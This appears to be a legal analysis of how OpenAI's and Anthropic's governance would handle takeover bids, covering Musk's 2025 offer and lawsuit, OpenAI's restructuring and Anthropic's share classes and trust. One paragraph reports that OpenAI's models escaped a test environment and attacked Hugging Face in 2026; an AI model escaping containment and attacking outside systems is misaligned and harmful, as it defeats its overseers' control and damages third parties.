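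The refusal had a strong legal basis. Twitter's directors had to consider whether their shareholders would ever be offered $54.20 a share again, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. Its directors could reasonably doubt that selling the lab to a rival's owner would serve humanity better than keeping it. They also did not need a poison pill, because a charity has no owners who could sell it to a bidder without the board's approval.

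The bid was more effective as an argument about price. OpenAI's own plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and Not For Private Gain cites reports from January 2025 that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth about $30 billion. Musk offered $97.4 billion, more than three times as much. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, argued that a board intent on turning OpenAI into a for-profit business had to compensate the charity fairly for the control it was losing, and promised to match or beat any higher bid. An attorney general could reasonably ask why the nonprofit should hand control to OpenAI's investors for so much less than Musk would pay.

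There were decent reasons not to compare Musk's offer directly with OpenAI's plan. The nonprofit would have kept a stake in a growing company under OpenAI's plan but not under Musk's. His offer also depended on an inspection of the books that never took place, and he was a competitor who stood to gain from delay. Still, a valuation adviser would have found the offer hard to ignore. OpenAI could weaken the comparison most simply by dropping its plan to take control away from the nonprofit, and it agreed to do so within three months.

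### The reversal, and what the nonprofit got

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the business after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of the Delaware and California attorneys general. The business would still become a PBC, with ordinary shares and no profit caps. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He said the change in structure was "not a sale".

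That label would have mattered little in court, because a charity that exchanges one set of rights for another must get fair value whether or not anyone calls the exchange a sale. OpenAI's nonprofit was giving up its claim to all profits above the caps in return for shares.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that included putting the mission first in safety decisions. Taylor acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of its discussions with the attorneys general. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

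OpenAI's soaring valuation explains only part of the increase from $30 billion to $130 billion, though Obsolete attributes all of it to the valuation. According to Not For Private Gain, the $30 billion stake would have been between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the October valuation of $500 billion, the same percentages would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $96 billion. The rest of the increase, at least $34 billion, came from a larger percentage. Musk's bid, the attorneys general and the campaigners may all have contributed to that, but no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

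Whether $130 billion was fair value depends mostly on how likely one thinks an enormous success is. Obsolete reports an estimate, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit. If its share would have been 90%, holding 26% instead costs it about $20 trillion in that outcome. If OpenAI stays at $500 billion, the nonprofit has gained about $120 billion, because it holds 26% of the company rather than 2%. The gain and the loss balance when the chance of the $30.9 trillion outcome is about 0.6%. Anyone who thinks that outcome is more likely than this should conclude, on these numbers, that the nonprofit got too little.

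This calculation is crude because it leaves out the warrant, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, and assumes that OpenAI would have done equally well under either structure, which OpenAI denied. But it shows why critics were so angry about a right that had never paid out anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, argued that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20–40% of the company, before counting the lost profits. His argument about control became weaker once the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the business's directors, because it had kept some of its control.

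The nonprofit had given up some of its control, however. Not For Private Gain describes its earlier power as "management-level" control and says it also lost the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to the technology no longer end at AGI. The group still considered the outcome inherently contrary to OpenAI's mission, but "a substantial improvement" on the December plan.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis took a bleaker view in Fortune, writing that every legal form OpenAI had adopted gave way to its need for capital. The company did change its form twice to attract investors, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board could not sustain its dismissal of Altman. But Gadinis leaves out that in 2025 OpenAI and its investors wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit kept it because two officials had the power to take a charity to court.

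That protection depends on the attorneys general. Obsolete reports that legal experts repeatedly said OpenAI should have had to prove that restructuring would advance its mission. It calls the question ultimately political, since both attorneys general are elected. OpenAI executives had reportedly suggested that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although Altman later said he had told the state's attorney general it would not. If an attorney general settles for conditions, almost nobody else can bring the case for the public, though Musk tried.

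### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims in the original complaint. Four of the claims against OpenAI and its leaders were due to go to trial, but Musk dropped the two fraud claims days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

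Musk's main remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had given his money specifically for a nonprofit that would develop safe AI for everyone, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken that trust by moving the nonprofit's staff and technology into a business that enriched investors and insiders. The other claim, unjust enrichment, sought the gains they had made from this. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), his lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

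OpenAI replied that the donations had carried no conditions, so there was no trust for Musk to enforce. It also said that he had supported creating a for-profit arm, had left when the others would not give him control, and had sued only after starting a competitor.

Musk also had to explain why a donor could sue, since the attorney general normally brings such suits. His lawyers argued that a California statute on charitable fundraising protected him because OpenAI had asked him for money. Both sides filed briefs on this question during the trial, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

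On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an order halting the conversion while the case was pending. To get such an order, a plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. She thought it debatable whether Musk's emails and donations had created a trust, but considered the issue important enough to offer an early trial. Obsolete notes that she also made clear that a court could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. The restructuring went ahead seven months before the case reached a verdict.

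The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The money would have gone to the nonprofit because, under Musk's theory of the case, the public had suffered the loss and he was only enforcing the trust. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

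On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, so his claims failed if he had known before 5 August 2021 about the conduct he was suing over. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known. OpenAI had pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company was formed in 2019. Musk had answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

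The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. She dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told Daily Journal that it was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", while Musk called it a "calendar technicality", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Savitt has a point, because the jury had to decide what Musk knew and when, and it did not accept his account. But it did not decide the questions that matter beyond this case: whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether the conversion served the nonprofit's purpose. The jury's finding about when Musk knew of the alleged breach was not a finding that a breach had occurred.

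Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid "creating a precedent to loot charities". The verdict creates no such precedent, because it establishes only that Musk waited too long to sue. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, so Musk would probably need to show a legal error, such as a mistake about when the three years began. Even if he succeeded, the likely result would be another trial. As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no decision on an appeal. His companies have a separate case against OpenAI due for trial in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), but it concerns competition between chatbots and does not involve charity law.

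The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. They also have more time to sue than Musk had. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so the deadline for challenging the October 2025 restructuring would fall in 2035. Both offices agreed not to object to that deal, so neither is likely to challenge it now unless OpenAI breaks the conditions it accepted.

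## What would OpenAI's directors have to do if a bid arrived?

Nobody can take control of OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, without the consent of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to its mission and can refuse any price. If the Foundation were willing to sell, OpenAI Group's directors would have to compare the bidders, and the company's certificate of incorporation bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. It is unclear from the published terms whether choosing a buyer counts as a safety and security issue.

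The attorneys general of California and Delaware set most of these terms in October 2025 as conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Their lists are nearly identical.

### Who must approve a sale

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, OpenAI Group needs its written approval before signing an agreement for a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum. Start-up investors use "Deemed Liquidation Event" to mean a deal that lets shareholders cash out, such as a merger or a sale of control, but the memorandum refers to other documents for the exact definition. OpenAI Group also needs approval to change its mission, to issue more Class N shares, or to create most other kinds of shares with voting rights on directors.

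A buyer might try to remove these rights through a merger, which can replace a company's certificate without a formal amendment. Delaware courts have allowed this where shareholders' protection covered only amendments. But in *Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger because their protection extended to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". OpenAI's similarly worded terms cover any change, "including by way of merger or otherwise", that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

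A hostile buyer could offer to buy shares directly from shareholders other than the Foundation. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group, employees and other investors held 47%, and the Foundation held 26%. Even a buyer who acquired the entire 74% outside the Foundation could not appoint a majority of the board. However, Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, that takes about 49% of the company, so the buyer would need some of Microsoft's stake. The Foundation could then fill the empty seats with people who shared the dismissed directors' views. Fried and Reiter therefore think the power has "little bite", while Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use it against directors they think care too much about the mission.

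A friendly merger would need approval from the boards of OpenAI Group and the Foundation, and normally a shareholder vote. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or an amendment that materially weakens its Class N rights. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI could not lawfully agree to a sale within two weeks of an offer, as Twitter's board did with Musk's, because the Foundation has to consent before OpenAI Group signs.

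The notice gives the attorney general time to act but not a veto, so California would have to persuade a court to stop a sale. The terms may also have a gap. The Foundation has its special rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares. The list of events that require notice does not mention giving them up. Doing so would very likely count as a change of control, but the memorandum does not define that term.

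### How the mission-only clause works

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a certificate of incorporation limit the board's authority, and OpenAI Group's certificate does so by restricting what directors may consider. On safety and security issues, they "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. On everything else, they follow the balancing requirement that applies to any public benefit corporation (PBC).

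Section 365(a) requires the directors of every PBC to balance three interests, and section 141(a) does not clearly allow a certificate to remove a duty that another section imposes. The certificate's drafters seem to have anticipated this problem. In the text that Fried and Reiter quote, the directors put the mission first "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors", as if they had balanced the interests once, in advance, for all safety decisions. A court would have good reason to accept that, since section 365(a) sets no minimum weight for shareholders' financial interests, but no court appears to have ruled on such a clause.

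The certificate also protects directors who obey the clause from "any liability whatsoever", without the conditions in the statutory safe harbour for PBC directors. But a director who used safety as an excuse to favour a buyer offering him a job would not be protected, because he would not be considering only the mission.

The clause is much stricter than ordinary balancing in one respect, because a shareholder can more easily prove that directors broke a ban on considering money than that they struck the wrong balance. An email in which a director weighed the share price against the risk of releasing a model would be evidence of a breach at OpenAI Group, but at an ordinary PBC it would suggest that the director was doing the job properly.

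Still, excluding financial considerations does not guarantee caution. The certificate defines the mission without the word "safe" and mentions developing AI safely only among the efforts that the company "may" support. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's 2025 tax filing had dropped all references to safety from its mission statement. A director who sincerely believed that faster releases would cure diseases sooner could approve a risky model without considering profit.

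### Is a sale a safety and security issue?

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", but the term includes all decisions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the right covers a sale.

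A sale looks like a safety issue because the new owner would decide how to guard the models and when to release them. If the buyer acquired every share, it could also remove the mission-only clause. Because the clause expressly covers the committee's decisions, the committee could strengthen this argument by making its own decision about the deal, such as requiring any buyer to keep certain safeguards.

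However, the memorandum lists sales separately, among the transactions that need the Foundation's approval, and does not mention safety there. Almost everything an AI lab does has some effect on safety. If any such effect were enough to make a decision a safety issue, the balancing requirement would hardly ever apply at OpenAI Group. Fried and Reiter come close to accepting this result. They expect safety issues to arise in many AI projects, which would often leave directors free, or even obliged, to ignore profit.

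Under the most workable reading, directors would treat safety issues separately from ordinary business matters such as price, financing and timing. They would first rule out any buyer that would not secure the models and keep adequate safeguards, whatever it offered, and then balance the usual three interests in choosing among the rest. The wording gives this reading some support, since the clause applies "in respect of" safety and security issues, not to whole transactions that raise them.

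OpenAI Group's board would have to form a view first. The committee could disagree and claim its right of approval, and the Foundation could settle the matter by refusing consent. If the dispute went to court, a Delaware judge would probably interpret the certificate, but under the memorandum, disputes about its own terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### Two bids for OpenAI

Suppose one buyer offers $500 billion in cash for OpenAI Group and will keep its safety commitments, and another offers $550 billion and will drop them. With its 26% stake, the Foundation would receive $130 billion from the first buyer or $143 billion from the second. The other shareholders would receive $37 billion less if the first buyer won.

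If the whole sale is a safety issue, OpenAI Group's directors must ignore the $50 billion difference and choose the buyer who is better for the mission. They would have to do the same if the difference were $250 billion. If the sale is not a safety issue, *Drakes Landing* suggests that informed and disinterested directors may accept either bid. If only part of the decision is a safety issue, they must reject the higher bidder if its plans are unsafe, but they may accept its bid if they conclude that its own safeguards are adequate.

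The Foundation's board would then have to make its own decision, under different duties. It can disregard the $37 billion, because it does not exist to enrich investors, but its own extra $13 billion is harder to disregard, because it could spend that money on the mission. The Foundation is also a shareholder of OpenAI Group, however, and the mission-only clause bars the Group's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests. The nine people who sit on both boards might therefore have to ignore the $13 billion when acting for the Group and consider it when acting for the Foundation.

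The Foundation would also have to get fair value for both its 26% stake in OpenAI Group and its control of the company. Most of the $97.4 billion Musk offered in 2025 was for control and for profits above the old caps, so a buyer who offered the Foundation the same price per share as other shareholders might not be offering enough.

Refusing both bids would be easiest to defend. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a controlling shareholder can owe duties to the other shareholders when it blocks a deal, but they doubt that those duties would restrain the Foundation much. On safety matters, the Foundation would be following the same mission that OpenAI Group's certificate puts first, and on other matters the balancing requirement lets it give profit a low weight.

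### Who could sue

Microsoft owns far more than the 2% of shares that an investor in a private PBC needs to sue over the balancing requirement. If the directors took the $500 billion, Microsoft could argue that the sale was not a safety issue and that they had failed to inform themselves about the price. Microsoft would then have to overcome the same safe harbour that defeated MPower's shareholders.

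If the directors took the $550 billion, a shareholder who cared about safety could accuse them of improperly considering money. Few investors with a 2% stake would want to make that argument. A smaller shareholder might claim that the 2% rule does not apply because the suit would enforce the mission-only clause rather than the balancing requirement, but the statute does not resolve whether that is correct.

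Members of the public cannot sue over either choice, but the attorneys general can act for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorney general could ask a court to stop the Foundation from consenting to a sale that would damage its mission.

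Pennsylvania's attorney general did something similar in 2002, when the charitable trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the company. A court temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. The trust existed to fund a school, so a high price served its purpose more directly than it would serve the OpenAI Foundation's. An attorney general who opposed a sale of OpenAI to a careless buyer would therefore have a stronger argument than Pennsylvania's did.

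### The promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. An ordinary company would find this promise very hard to keep. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

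The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. Under the 2025 conditions, OpenAI Group must publish the Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate, and Not For Private Gain concluded that it would have to be there to bind the company legally. An attorney general could perhaps argue that a board had broken the 2025 conditions by ignoring the promise, but a rival lab could not sue to demand help.

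Directors who kept the promise would have a good defence against shareholders, even though keeping it could destroy much of the company's value. The Charter bases the promise on the fear of a race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". There is therefore a strong argument that leaving the race is a safety issue, and on safety issues the directors may not consider shareholders' money at all. If a court disagreed, the safe harbour would probably still protect an informed and disinterested board, especially one that had obtained something in return, such as shares in the rival. The Foundation would have to approve any sale of material assets. Antitrust law is a separate obstacle, because competitors generally cannot agree to stop competing.

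The directors could also easily avoid ever acting on the promise, because they decide which rivals share OpenAI's values and who is ahead. Not For Private Gain reported that Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A board that believed him could say that no rival was going to get there first. The promise would matter more if a leading rival with a good safety record made the lower of two bids, because the directors could then cite the Charter as a reason to accept the lower bid.

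### Would the same people say no to themselves?

The Foundation's veto would matter only if its board were willing to use it. Nearly all of its directors would already have considered the bid as directors of OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power over appointments would be "effectively meaningless" if they were loyal mainly to the business. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

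OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance", and the 2025 conditions require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. Training seems a weak remedy when tens of billions of dollars are at stake. The conditions also gave the Foundation until October 2026 to have at least two directors who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation could ask such directors to review a bid with their own lawyers, but the memorandum does not require this.

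The Class N shares may protect OpenAI's leaders as much as its mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off Musk. A board can use such rights to refuse any buyer, including a careful one.

OpenAI's nonprofit has shown some willingness to interfere with the business. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety, although it had to take him back within days. The Safety and Security Committee has also twice formally requested delays to models. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, therefore overstated the case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. However, none of these actions involved turning down a buyer.

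Outsiders also cannot easily check whether directors obey the mission-only clause. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause after the attack. But the public does not know what the directors were told, or whether money influenced any decision, so the attack is better evidence of poor safeguards than of a breach of the clause.

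Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the terms, and say nobody else could do much if they didn't. In 2025, the two offices did get OpenAI to abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said afterwards that his office would keep "a close eye" on the company, as Not For Private Gain noted. But California's memorandum can end if both sides agree in writing, so a future attorney general could negotiate weaker conditions.

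### What a public listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a share offering. It had not decided on timing, and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of the work still needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The window moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

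Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate as of early September 2026, and asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing. Companies usually adopt a new certificate when they go public. The Foundation would have to approve any change to the mission and any change that disproportionately harmed its Class N rights, and California would get 21 days' notice of a material cut to those rights. The committee's approval right is less secure because it is in a contract. The attorney general must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

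A listing would also make it easier to sue over the balancing requirement, because shareholders would need only $2 million of stock. That would help investors who thought the directors had used safety as an excuse to reject a good price, and equally those who thought the directors had sold to a careless buyer without properly weighing the public's interests.

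## What would happen if someone tried to buy Anthropic?

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot force a sale, and they could not normally vote one down. A merger would need approval from the board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects, and then from the seven co-founders, who have held a majority of the general shareholder vote since the November 2026 listing. The trust's directors and the founders can therefore each block a sale. But the founders can reportedly overrule the trust if employees side with them, so the trust's refusal might not be final.

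### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
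| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the general vote decides most matters put to shareholders and elects three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, although one of those choices needs further approval.

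The founders' voting majority does not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders together own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but neither those gifts nor selling more stock to the public would reduce the votes of the Class F share.

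Class F has two limits. First, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of the Class A votes favoured a merger while the founders were deadlocked, 70% of the Class F votes would also count in favour, so the public would in effect decide. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), which could matter in a close Class A vote. Second, Class F disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

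The largest outside investors have no general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, and that both hold Class N shares. These shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore sell a bidder shares that carry votes, even though it cannot vote them itself.

### What the trust can and cannot do

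Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who would gain the power to elect more of its directors over time, eventually a majority. Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of the seven directors. In October the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and can renew their own one-year terms without limit.

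*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Because the Class T share has no general vote, the trustees would not vote on a merger. They would have to rely on the four directors they elect, but they cannot give those directors orders. Under Delaware law, directors owe the same duties to the company and all its shareholders, regardless of who elected them. If the four were about to approve a sale to a careless buyer, the trustees' main remedy would be to replace them before they signed.

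That remedy is useful only if the trustees hear about the deal in time. Shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation required it to notify the trust before certain actions, including a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable model. The rule on models is valuable because a larger company can hire a lab's staff and license its models without a shareholder vote, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

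### Two bids for Anthropic

Suppose one buyer offers $100 a share and will keep Anthropic's safety commitments, while another offers $110 and will drop them. With 17 billion shares, the bids are worth $1.7 trillion and $1.87 trillion. Very few companies could make either bid, and they would probably pay mostly in their own shares. Anthropic's shareholders would then own part of the buyer, so the directors would have a financial reason to care about each buyer's safety plans, unlike in a cash sale.

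If the sale counted as a safety issue, OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore the $170 billion difference between the bids. Anthropic's directors have to weigh it, because the company describes their duty as the ordinary balancing requirement of a public benefit corporation (PBC). After *Drakes Landing*, informed and disinterested directors could probably accept either bid. They could defend the higher one as good for the public because Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, and at $110 a share the fund would have about $8.5 billion more to give away.

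The founders have a large personal interest in the price. The higher bid would add $2.4 billion to the value of each founder's shares, or $480 million after they donate the 80% they have pledged. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela both sit on the board. Their shareholdings alone would not usually give them a conflict of interest under the PBC statute, but a bidder's promise to keep them in charge could.

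If the board chose the $100 bid, the founders could refuse to vote for it and hope to sell to the $110 bidder, but they could not make the board accept that bidder while the trust's four directors opposed it. If the four directors instead preferred the $110 bid, the founders could block it to protect the safety commitments. Anthropic would stay independent unless one side changed its mind or overrode the other.

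### A hostile offer

A buyer refused by the board could offer $110 directly to the shareholders. If everyone except the founders accepted, the buyer would spend almost $1.7 trillion on about 90% of Anthropic and its future profits, but would hold less than half of the general vote. The founders could outvote it in electing three directors, and the trust would still choose the other four, so the buyer could not elect anyone to the board.

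A buyer could not force a merger either. Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger agreement before shareholders can vote on it, so public shareholders could not start the process even if they all wanted the deal. Anthropic's directors would therefore not need a poison pill, and a court would not have to decide whether a public benefit corporation may use one to protect its mission.

The buyer's best hope would be that the founders could not agree on how to vote the Class F share. A buyer with most of the Class A shares could then win all three seats filled by the general vote. Those seats are a minority of the board, so the buyer would still need at least one of the trust's directors to support a merger.

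Shareholders who wanted the $110 might sue the founders for blocking the sale. They would very probably lose, because a controlling shareholder can generally refuse to sell, whatever the price. In *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a majority owner has no duty to sell its shares just because the other shareholders would profit. The founders could turn down a buyer because they distrusted its safety plans, or because they liked running the company, without proving that Anthropic was worth more than the offer.

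A board also doesn't normally have to take control away from a controlling shareholder so that other shareholders can get a better price. In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), a family with about half the shares of Katy Industries had proposed to buy the rest. An outside group offered a higher price for the whole company, but the family refused to sell. Other shareholders wanted the board to give the outside group an option on new shares, which would have diluted the family's votes. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to order this. It reasoned that the board had no duty to dilute a controlling family that wasn't abusing its power, and that the higher price partly paid for control that the family already had.

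In 2025 Delaware adopted a statutory definition of a controlling shareholder that covers anyone who holds most of the votes in general director elections or can choose a majority of the board. The founders' company probably meets the first test and the trust the second. A shareholder could therefore accuse either of disloyalty, but would find it particularly hard to show that the trustees had refused a sale for selfish reasons, since they own none of the stock.

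### If the founders want to sell and the trust's directors refuse

With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could vote down a merger that the other three supported, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to bypass the board. Selling substantially all of Anthropic's assets would also require approval from both the board and the stockholders.

An empty board seat could change the result. As of 7 October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May, according to loops. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so the trust could have lost a three–three vote because it had been slow to fill the seat.

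The founders' other option is to overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described the arrangement as experimental and said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis from the project AI Lab Watch, found two thresholds for this in an earlier certificate. One required approval from several groups of shareholders voting separately, including 75% of most of the voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all the voting power, excluding the trust's shares and the non-voting preferred stock.

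It was unclear whether these thresholds were the ones Anthropic had announced. According to the same analysis, another clause could be read to mean that the trust's shares would last forever unless the trust agreed to convert them. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the certificate that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the then-unpublished trust agreement. Fortune had reported in June that Fried and Reiter had already identified an investor supermajority's power of termination as a weakness in the arrangement.

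Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its S-1 on 26 October. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes it as voting on specified protections. Both descriptions would fit a rule that the founders need the employees' Class E votes to change the trust's powers.

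If that is how the override works, the listing took the power to remove the trust away from outside investors and gave it to insiders. This makes the trust safer from a hostile buyer, who could have bought its way towards 85% of the old votes but cannot buy the founders' votes on the market. It gives no protection against a friendly buyer. Founders who had won over the employees could take away the trust's right to choose directors, elect a new board with their 50.1%, have that board approve the merger, and then approve it themselves as shareholders, all without any votes from the public.

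It is hard to predict whether Anthropic's employees would go along with a takeover. OpenAI's experience suggests they might not defend the trust. After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Because Anthropic is now listed, its employees have less need of a takeover to sell their shares. They also lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, Rijo reports, so a competing lab could not hire a few hundred of them and use their votes against the trust.

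The founders could also leave and join the buyer. The trust could not stop them, but they would not bring Anthropic with them. If fewer than three stayed in the company that holds the Class F share, the share would lapse after 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

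### What the founders would owe others if they sold

A controlling shareholder who sells may usually charge more for shares that carry control and keep the difference. The seller has to be more careful when the whole company is being sold and every shareholder is supposed to get the same price. In *Delphi Financial* (2012), the founder of an insurance company held about 13% of the shares but nearly half the votes. When a Japanese insurer offered to buy the company, he demanded about $9 a share more than other shareholders would get, although the company's certificate of incorporation promised everyone the same price. The Court of Chancery thought he had probably breached his duties, but it let the shareholders vote on the deal because blocking it might have cost them a large premium over the market price.

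Anthropic's Class F share has no claim on profits, but a buyer might pay a great deal to have the founders vote it in favour of a merger. Other shareholders could challenge such a payment as a benefit that only the founders received. Under Delaware's 2025 amendments, the founders could protect the payment from that challenge by getting the informed approval of disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders. If they sought the shareholders' approval, public investors would have a vote that mattered, though it would be about how to divide the price.

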